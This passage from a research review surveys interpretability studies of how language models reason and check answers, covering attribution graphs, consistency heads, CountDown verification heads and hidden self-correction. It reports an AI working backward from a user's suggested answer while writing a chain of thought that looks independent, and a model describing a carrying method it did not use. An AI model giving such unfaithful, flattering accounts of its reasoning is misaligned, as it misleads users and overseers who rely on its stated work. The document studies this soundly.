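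To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this version adjusts the transcoder's predictions by their error, which preserves the original feed-forward outputs. The errors appear in the graph as uninterpretable nodes. The researchers also freeze the attention shares at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, though it may use a different mechanism.

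With attention frozen, the influences on a feature simply add up. Each arrow in the graph has a weight:

influence of feature s on feature t = strength of s × connection from s to t

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives inputs of 3 from features about Texas, 2 from features about naming a capital, and −1 from an error node. Its total input is 4, and the Texas features contribute the most.

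The graph for a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers label the features and group related ones by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the finished graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in the model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their way of intervening guarantees agreement with the graph for certain direct effects, so agreement on those effects is not evidence that the graph is right. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

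### A fact in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

The graph showed signs of both a multi-step path and a shortcut. On the multi-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

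In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the answer changed to match the new intermediate step.

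This is reasoning in the broad sense, and the model did it within a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. It is less clear whether the computation meets the strict standard. Other swaps also worked, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. A rule that worked equally well for any territory and its capital would not need this stronger activation.

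### Adding by two routes

The same model adds 36 and 59 correctly without writing any steps. People usually learn to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that run in parallel instead:

| Path | What it takes from the prompt | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

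The two results together give 95. The estimate can be rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything from 91 to 99. But if the estimate were 89, the closest would be 85. This mechanism should therefore sometimes produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten, such as 112 instead of 102.

The model apparently reused part of its addition circuit in a text with no plus sign. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year "1995". The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

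When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation and the computation differ because a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learns to add by whatever means improve its predictions. Claude gave its explanation after answering, so this is evidence about how the model explains past answers. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those digits to get the answer.

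### Whether heuristics add up to reasoning

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar finding about arithmetic in open models. Nikankin and colleagues located a circuit for simple arithmetic and examined its individual neurons. A small share of the neurons performed most of the computation, each by applying a simple heuristic. For example, a neuron might activate when a number in the problem falls within a certain range, and then raise the scores of the answers that fit. These heuristics, combined in no particular order, explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

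Combining heuristics can be reasoning in the broad sense. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are intermediate conclusions that together support 95 and exclude the alternatives. Each path also computes something about the sum, so the process differs from judging how plausible 95 looks.

The strict sense requires a procedure that works for any numbers. Carrying does, because the same rule applies to each new column. Heuristics about ranges work only where the ranges are narrow enough to single out one answer, and a model may have learned suitable ranges for two-digit numbers but not for nine-digit ones. But if the two paths gave the right answer for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they would be an unusual but correct procedure for adding numbers in that range. In McCracken and colleagues' account, the modular-addition networks similarly combine several partial constraints that overlap at the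 right answer. Calling a method a heuristic therefore doesn't settle whether the model reasons, but it does suggest looking for failures on larger numbers and on sums where the estimate is poor.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

Attribution graphs can also expose a derivation that only looks independent. In another case, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote a chain of thought that gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4.

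According to the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Features for the suggested 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4/5 = 0.8, and suppressing them moved the model away from that value. The researchers then varied the suggested answer, and each time Claude's steps led to the new one. In the same test on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude calculated the root of 64 and got 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

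The cosine case fails the first condition for analytic verification because the model's result depended on the answer the user proposed. Someone who read only the chain of thought would see a calculation that confirmed the user's work. Varying that hint is enough to reveal the dependence, and the graph also shows how the hint influenced the result. But the graph does not explain why the model used the hint at all. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these prompts, so this case was easier than auditing an unfamiliar model.

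### Judging a step from its graph

These cases all required people to study one graph at a time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated the process to see whether the graphs of right and wrong reasoning steps differ in general. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied decorative steps.) They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta that isn't a reasoning model, on three tasks:

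- evaluating logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True",
- evaluating arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers,
- solving the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

The researchers built an attribution graph at the last token of each written step. They summarized the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. For the first two tasks, a program and a larger language model each labeled the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The GSM8K labels came from the larger model alone, and some were checked by hand.

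These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Best method using only output scores | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Graph classifier trained on logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

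The graph classifier did best on every task when it had trained on that task. Its advantage over the probe is hard to interpret because the probe was weak. The probe used activations averaged over the whole step, and on two tasks its best layer was layer 0, where the model has not yet processed the tokens. The methods that use only output scores are a tougher comparison, and the graph classifier beat them by 7 to 17 points.

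Even at 0.92, the classifier would not be a practical checker. When it caught 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flagged 37% of the right ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so among 10,000 steps it would catch about 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on logic, it did worse than guessing on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different traces, so their classifier had not learned a general sign of error.

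Another of their results suggests that part of the signal has little to do with executing the step. They also built graphs at the end of the *previous* step, before the model had written any of the next one. These graphs worked just as well on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.70, and still reached 0.86 on arithmetic. They can't contain the result of checking a step that doesn't exist yet, but they may reflect how hard that step is, or a wrong plan that is already forming. Difficulty can't fully explain the arithmetic result, since the classifier kept its advantage when the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operations.

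The researchers also used the graphs to correct two errors. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. After the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7, multiplied by 7 and got the correct answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model's answer changed from −42 to the correct −41.

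Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns they found help cause errors, but two examples without controls are weak support. Suppressing a multiplication feature in the last layer makes the model less likely to write a multiplication, which helps when multiplying is the mistake and would presumably hurt when it is the right next step. The researchers also knew which correction each problem needed. A better test would apply the same rule to hundreds of flagged steps, compare the results with those for random features of similar strength, and count how many correct steps become wrong.

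Throughout this work, a separate classifier checks the model's steps, and the model never receives the classifier's output. Even a perfect classifier would show only that right and wrong steps leave different traces in the computation, which could happen in a model that never checks its own steps.

The classifier checks whether a computation resembles earlier ones that turned out well, without working out 5 + 9 itself. This is a judgment of plausibility rather than analytic verification, applied to activations instead of text, and like other such judgments it can miss errors that resemble correct steps. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay in a dense cluster within the region of the right ones.

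### A contest to predict which solutions are robust

Case studies are hard to compare, and researchers usually choose which ones to publish. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to much current work and proposes a competition with a common score. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, an existing contest for models that solve olympiad problems.

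An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. It has to predict whether the model will still succeed on the changed versions. The organizers generate these versions by writing each problem as a template with a short program that computes the answer. For a triangle problem, they can change the lengths of the sides and calculate the new solution automatically. The model counts as not robust if it fails on most of the changed versions, and the organizers can leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

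The plan includes 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for the test. With at least eight models, that makes about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Half of the problems have never appeared online. A separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion weights allows methods that need a lot of compute, such as transcoders.

The organizers tested two simple methods on an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. A probe on the activations at the end of the question predicted robustness with 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), where guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought reached 69% (±10 points). Štefánik and colleagues took this to suggest that the task is feasible but difficult. The probe beat guessing by about its margin of error, so only the confidence signal shows much promise.

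The question comes close to testing for reasoning in the strict sense, because a model that applies a general procedure should succeed whatever the lengths of the sides. A prediction about unseen variants is also a harder test than finding a plausible explanation in a graph, because the prediction can be wrong. But a program could score well without understanding the mechanism, by detecting that the model is unsure or has memorized a published problem. Success would be more informative if it carried over to types of change not seen in training, or if the program could identify the step that would fail.

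### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes from that quarter, and the researchers add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases therefore show that Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes uses a two-step lookup and a two-path addition, but not how often it works this way.

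The graphs follow the information that attention moves between tokens, but they hold attention patterns fixed and so can't show why it moved. When Claude gave the opposite of "small", for example, the features for "opposite" worked partly by changing where attention heads attended, which the graph could not show. This is a serious gap for questions about checking, because a model that compares its own result with a proposed answer might well do so by directing attention from one to the other. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 follow-up that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

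The transcoder can also distort the computation. Because its features can write directly to every later layer, it can represent a chain of steps as several direct effects and still predict the right outputs. This would hide an intermediate step rather than invent one, so it doesn't cast doubt on the Texas step in the Dallas case. But it does mean that a model may have carried out a derivation even if none appears in its graph.

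Outsiders can't check the graphs of Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented it, including for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These models are very small by late-2026 standards, and a mechanism found in one of them may not exist in a much larger model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda,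 Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The decision makes it less likely that anyone will soon trace a whole derivation and comparison through a leading model, but it doesn't undermine the Dallas or addition results, which rest on their own interventions. Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so more of any checking it does could happen only in its activations.

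## Experiments on how models check answers

A classifier can use attribution graphs to flag a model's wrong steps, but the classifier does the checking. Other experiments examine what happens inside a model when it has to check answers itself. Their results differ, partly because they test different kinds of checking. Judging a finished sum, recognizing the solution to a puzzle and recovering from a mistake in earlier reasoning don't require the same computation.

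### Comparing digits instead of adding

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution adds 5 and 8, states how many apples Jane has, and ends with "The above reasoning is". The model had to complete that sentence with a word such as "valid" or "invalid", without writing anything else first.

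Every problem added two single digits with a sum of at least 10. The researchers introduced errors by replacing the sum with another number from 10 to 19. In some prompts only one of the two numbers was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others the same wrong number appeared twice: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and also accepted the correct version of it:

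| Model | Weights | Wrong sum, right final number | Same wrong number twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 41.0% |

When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", every model gave the right sum every time. The version of Qwen with extra mathematics training was the best at catching errors that made the two numbers differ and the worst at catching errors that left them the same.

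To find out why, the researchers looked for the circuit that produces the verdict. They used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching that estimates the effect of every connection at once. For each of eight sentence patterns, 100 to 900 connections (under 0.1% of the total) reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for "valid" or "invalid". Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

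Some attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, compare digits. The model reads numbers one digit at a time, and one head in layer 12 attends from each digit of the final number to the digit in the same position in the sum. If the numbers are 16 and 13, attention is high between the two 1s and low between the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 13 or both are 16, it is high for both pairs. A model that relies on these heads will miss any error that appears in both the sum and the final number.

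The researchers then ran prompts in which the same wrong number appeared twice, but gave six of the heads the attention pattern from a prompt in which the numbers disagreed. The model became much better at rejecting the wrong solutions. As a control, they patched six random heads. In the intervention, the researchers multiplied the patched attention by about three, so the shares no longer added up to one, which never happens in normal use. The heads can control the verdict under these conditions, but because of this scaling, the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

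Bertolazzi and colleagues think the model doesn't use the sum it can compute because the sum arrives too late. Linear probes could reliably read the correct sum only from higher layers, after the consistency heads had made their comparison. To test this explanation, the researchers copied activations from a high layer to a low one. In the prompt with "5 + 8 = 16", once the model has read the 1 of "16", its upper layers are preparing to predict the next digit, which should be 3. The researchers took the activation at that position from layer 22 and added it to layer 1 at the next position, where the model reads the 6. This gave the lower layers information about the correct digit as well as the wrong one.

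In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on repeated errors rose around 81 percentage points. The score also requires accepting correct solutions, so the change can't have worked by making the model reject everything. Two other models also improved a lot, but Llama improved only modestly. A stricter control would insert the activation for a different sum, such as 12, and test whether the model then rejected a correct 13.

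Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Probes also had some success in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Math, which were the best and worst of the four models at catching repeated errors, so having the sum early doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The researchers also acknowledge that edge attribution patching can miss parts of a circuit.

These models do not meet all four conditions for analytic verification. They can derive 13, and their verdict depends on a comparison, but they compare the two numbers in the text with each other instead of with 13. The consistent error reveals this because its matching numbers are a misleading cue. Unlike a preference for familiar-looking equations, this shortcut involves a real operation on the numbers, and it would catch a copying mistake.

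The models had to give a verdict without writing anything first. If a model first wrote "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 would be in the text as tokens, and the lowest layers could read it at every later position. The model could then use heads that compare digits to check the answer.

### Matching a result to a target

Lee and colleagues trained a CountDown model that writes out each attempt before judging it. They started with Qwen2.5-3B and used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions in the right format, following the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Training made its output so uniform that every attempt ended in either "(this works)" or a phrase like "(not 28)". They could therefore examine the activations just before each verdict.

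Researchers trained probes to distinguish a model's successful attempts from its failed ones. The probes were more than 90% accurate in all but the first few layers. The researchers then looked for feed-forward neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same directions as the probes. Some of these neurons promote words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly", while others promote "failed" or "impossible", often in Chinese.

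Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had reached that number. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads, nearly all in the first 22 layers. To link attention heads to the "success" neurons, they scored each head by how strongly its output weights would activate those neurons. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads, one after another, until the model stopped recognizing correct solutions, which took only three heads, all in layer 17.

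The mechanism appears to work like this:

1. The model writes out the value of an attempt, such as 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.
2. The heads attend to the 28 in the prompt.
3. Their output activates the "success" neurons in later layers.
4. Those neurons raise the score of "this", and the model writes "this works".

Lee and colleagues switched off the three heads on 300 problems that the model normally solved. The model then almost always failed to recognize its solution and kept searching, and the activations of most of the main success neurons fell to around zero or below. As baselines, they switched off five random sets of three heads and five random sets of 33. These baselines are fairly weak, because a random head usually has nothing to do with the target. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, of up to 17 heads, that also stopped the model from recognizing solutions when switched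 off, so the three heads are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

Switching off the success neurons had a weaker effect. The token "this" became less likely but usually remained the most likely one. Switching off the failure neurons as well made the model fail more often. Inactive neurons in this model have a small negative activation instead of zero, so inactive failure neurons push the output toward "success", and switching them off removes that push.

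Reinforcement learning seems to have refined a mechanism the model already had. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen model five worked examples of the puzzle so that it would use the same format. Switching off the 33 heads still disrupted nearly all its verdicts, at least temporarily, but switching off the three heads had less effect than in the trained model.

Results were less clear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights. Of its 1,920 heads, 552 put at least 5% of their attention on the target. The researchers narrowed these down to 351 heads whose removal made the model reject nearly every correct attempt at first. But it usually corrected itself, for example by writing, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With a 10% threshold for choosing heads, the intervention caused lasting failures in only 0.4% of cases and temporary ones in 25%.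 The larger model seems to have other ways to recognize a solution. Removing 351 heads, or 18% of the total, is also much less precise than removing three, so its effects are harder to interpret.

The small model meets the second and third conditions well, since it compares its result with the target and its verdict depends on the comparison. Whether it meets the first is more doubtful. In one published transcript, the model has to reach 46 using 3, 87 and 38. It tries 87 − 38 − 3, writes "116 - 3 = 113", and marks the attempt "not 46". The attempt was correct, because 87 − 38 is 49 and 49 − 3 is 46. The model compared 113 with 46 correctly but did not catch its earlier subtraction error.

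On the same problem, Lee and colleagues added the probe's success direction to the model's later layers. The model then wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" after an attempt that came to 52. Adding the direction can therefore make the model declare success when its result doesn't match the target. The researchers give only a few examples of such steering and no success rates.

The prompt in CountDown also contains the correct value, so the model doesn't have to work it out, which is the hardest part of checking a claim such as "17 × 6 = 112". Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification. They speculate, but did not test, that models use similar activation patterns when they have to rely on prior knowledge.

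### Right answers after wrong reasoning

When the 14-billion-weight model corrected itself, the correction appeared in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model corrects itself without showing the correction in its reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B and three of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

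In one school mathematics problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers had GPT-5 write the start of a solution with an arithmetic mistake, here 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it at the beginning of the 32-billion-weight model's reasoning. The model continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and concluded that Janet earned $20. In the final answer it gave after this reasoning, the model wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs remained, and that Janet earned $18, which is correct.

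On the school problems, the R1 models left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they explicitly corrected the error in under 6%. On competition problems, they gave the right answer without correcting the error in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning more often, in 43% of school problems and 82% of competition problems.

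Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries *hidden self-correction*, and they tested two simpler explanations. One is that the models remembered the answers from training. The other is that they ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. These are the rates of silent recovery on school problems for the R1 models:

| Version of the test | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
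| Original | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems with different numbers and names | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Reasoning ends right after the error | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| Question removed before the model answers | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Final answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 32% | 55% | 63% |

The new problems make memory an unlikely explanation, but the evidence that the model isn't solving the problem again is much weaker. Removing the question was supposed to make the model depend on the faulty reasoning. In the published example, however, that reasoning still contained the 3, the 4, the 16 and the price, which are enough to redo the whole calculation. In the examples, the model does this openly, writing out 3 + 4 = 7, without remarking that the earlier result was wrong.

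Jia and Mu avoided this problem by having their model continue directly from the error. If a researcher asks for the answer in a separate turn, the model can start again from the question. A reasoning model may also be able to do this when it moves from its reasoning to its final answer.

Phan and colleagues looked for an internal signal of error detection. They took 1,000 training questions that a model answered correctly both with and without an injected error. For each run, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer, then calculated:

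critique vector = average activation after an injected error − average activation without one

The logit lens decoded this vector as "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually" in the 32-billion-parameter model, and as "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

Adding the vector made models better at finding mistakes in other solutions. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, overall accuracy rose by about 2 points for each model. Subtracting the vector lowered it by 1.5 to 4 points. The vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The original vector had a larger effect on problems with injected errors, of which Qwen3-4B solved 77% normally, almost 90% with the vector added and slightly over 50% with it subtracted.

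In one transcript, the 32-billion-weight model checked a solution that gave the value of 7 + 2 − 4 × (−5) as 30, when it is 29. Without steering, the model "double-checked" the step and wrote that 9 + 20 equals 30. This check failed the condition of independence because the new derivation reproduced the proposed answer. With the steering vector added, the model wrote that 9 + 20 is 29 and rejected the step.

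It is less certain that the vector represents error detection. The runs that produced it differ in whether the text contains a mistake, so the vector may partly represent the mistake's presence. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by applying a probe trained on the same contrast to runs in which the model had not recovered from the error. If the probe responded only to recovery, it should have classed almost none of these runs as recoveries, but in the original setting it classed 64% to 68% of them that way. The researchers treat these figures as close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the figures look more like evidence that the probe partly responds to the presence of a mistake.

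Among runs with an injected error, a new probe distinguished those in which the model recovered from those in which it did not, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on school problems. However, the activations came from the final answers, and right and wrong answers contain different text. The probe could be responding to text such as "3 + 4 = 7" rather than to the model noticing a mistake.

These results may also not apply to mistakes that models make themselves. On school problems without injected errors, Phan and colleagues found that when the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 5% to 11% of the time. This makes sense if the models solve the problem again. They can easily add 3 and 4, so a fresh attempt corrects an injected error. But when a model's own reasoning goes wrong, it is often because the model can't do some step, so a fresh attempt will probably fail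 too.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar limit with natural errors. Probes could predict which of a model's solutions were wrong, and a wrong solution usually got a higher error score than a right one to the same problem. The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. The 3-billion-weight model reached 62% accuracy when the probe chose among 12 solutions, compared with 75% when the researchers took the most common answer. Even asking for a revision only when the first answer was wrong raised accuracy by just one point.

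Yuan and colleagues measured whether changing the signal helped the models solve more problems, but not whether it made them reject more wrong answers. Their conclusion that the signal is diagnostic but not causal goes too far, because a model might use the signal for its verdict and still be unable to fix the error.

### Checking facts

A model can't check a fact by calculation. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied how models check facts using Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than most models in such experiments. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing any reasoning and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

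Gemma did better on answers that it had not chosen, and how much better depended on how plausible they were. Kumaran and colleagues report the results as d′, which measures how well someone tells two groups apart regardless of their general tendency to say yes. Gemma's d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Together with their measure of Gemma's bias toward "yes", these figures imply that it accepted roughly 31% of the plausible wrong answers and under 1% of the unrelated ones. Plausibility therefore affects Gemma's verdicts, but Gemma still rejected most of the plausible wrong answers, so it must be using other information as well.

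Among Gemma's wrong answers, the confidence it stated in words predicted which ones it would later reject with an AUROC of 0.74. The probability it assigned to an answer while writing it predicted this no better than chance (0.48), so that probability was not the source of the rejections.

A probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of outward signs. The signal there could not depend on the request to check, which came later. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, patching the activations at the line break restored some of Gemma's ability to detect errors. The signal therefore plays a causal role, although the last token of the answer also carries some of it.

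Kumaran and colleagues compare checking an answer to recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still know that a suggested name is wrong. Generating an answer corresponds to recall, and judging how well the finished answer fits the question corresponds to recognition.

If this is right, the process is not analytic verification. When Gemma rejected one of its wrong answers, it nearly always gave a new one, but only about 28% to 40% of the new answers were correct. It apparently rejected most of these wrong answers without having the right one to compare them with. This checking involves more than reacting to how common a phrase is, and it can be useful, since second attempts raised Gemma's overall accuracy to 79.2%. But it fails when a wrong answer fits the question well. The researchers also found the main patterns in Qwen2.5-7B and on a task about whether one sentence follows from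 another.

### Training models to check

Models may check answers poorly because their training rewards solving problems but not checking answers. To separate the two skills, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of each Qwen2.5 model they studied, using reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems. The other version also attempted the problems, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its answers were right. They trained this second version on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that it could not do well by always saying "correct".

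They then had the models judge solutions written by another model:

| Weights | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking, but this is true only of their two smaller models. The largest model they trained improved at checking by 4.4 points when trained to solve and 5.0 when trained to check, so the difference almost disappeared.

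Learning to check also made the models better at solving problems, even though they got no reward for solving them. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after training to check, compared with 38.9% after training to solve. The model trained to check also wrote about a quarter as much text. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave an average of 40.3%. When the researchers had models continue a solution that already contained mistakes, those trained to check were much more likely to reach the right answer.

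The reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, so this training could strengthen analytic verification or any shortcut that gives the same verdicts. For example, a model could learn that long solutions to hard problems tend to be wrong. Recovering from inserted mistakes is some evidence against a shortcut this crude. Repeating the interventions from *The Validation Gap* before and after training would be more informative, because it could show whether the model had begun to use its own sum.

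Other training methods target particular parts of the process. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trained a model to prefer correct steps, and only then to write steps that flag and repair errors. Training both skills at once can make errors in judging and repairing compound each other. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models with 2 to 12 billion weights to verify their answers to trivia questions. The models withheld wrong answers while keeping more of the right ones than under two other methods that also let models decline to answer.

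A model can also correct more of its errors if something else detects them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate steps, find the faulty one, and start again from the last correct step. When an outside checker reliably indicated whether the answer was right, this method improved results by 15% to 31%. Yuan and colleagues provided equally reliable information but only asked the model to revise, and gained just one point. Restarting from before the error may matter more than knowing that there is one.

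### From small models to frontier models

These studies intervened only on models with 32 billion weights or fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and outside researchers can't examine the weights of the leading closed models. Most of the models studied were also old by late 2026, and those in *The Validation Gap* had to answer without writing anything first.

These particular failures are therefore unlikely to carry over to frontier models. A frontier model would probably not accept "5 + 8 = 16", and even a small model could avoid the timing problem by writing 13 first. The three-head result is also unlikely to hold. Researchers had to remove only 3 heads from a 3-billion-weight model with one task, but 351 from a 14-billion-weight model with many tasks, and the larger model still recovered. A frontier model may have even more ways to reach the same verdict.

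Some findings are more likely to apply to other models. Consistency heads appeared in all four models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined, which came from three developers. Attention can easily compare tokens, so larger models probably have such heads too, even if they also use other checks. The studies also consistently show that a model's ability to produce an answer can differ from its ability to check one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats the two as separate for factual knowledge and follows both through training. Good performance on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, so people should be cautious about inferring from a frontier model's proofs that it checks its work.

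The test designs are the part of these experiments that applies best to other models. Anyone can give a closed model a solution that repeats a wrong number, with sums too large for it to have memorized, and compare its verdicts with and without written reasoning. If the model misses repeated errors much more often than inconsistent ones, it is probably comparing the numbers in the text. If it catches both, researchers would need access to its activations to find out how.

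The table compares the main studies with the four conditions for analytic verification. "Not shown" means the experiment did not establish whether the model meets the condition.

| Study | Derives the result independently | Compares it with the proposed answer | Verdict depends on that comparison | Stays right when cues mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues: sums | Can compute the sum, but apparently too late to use it | No, compares the two written numbers | No, depends on whether the written numbers match | Rarely, with 3% to 41% accuracy on repeated errors |
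| Lee and colleagues: CountDown | In writing, with some uncaught mistakes | Yes, with the target in the prompt | Yes in the small model, less clearly in the larger one | Not shown |
| Phan and colleagues: injected errors | Often, by calculating again in the final answer | Not shown | Not shown | Often for injected slips, rarely for the model's own errors |
| Kumaran and colleagues: trivia | Not shown, and unlikely in most rejections | Not shown | Not shown, though a signal after the answer affects the verdict | Partly, but accepts 68% of its own wrong answers |

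## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

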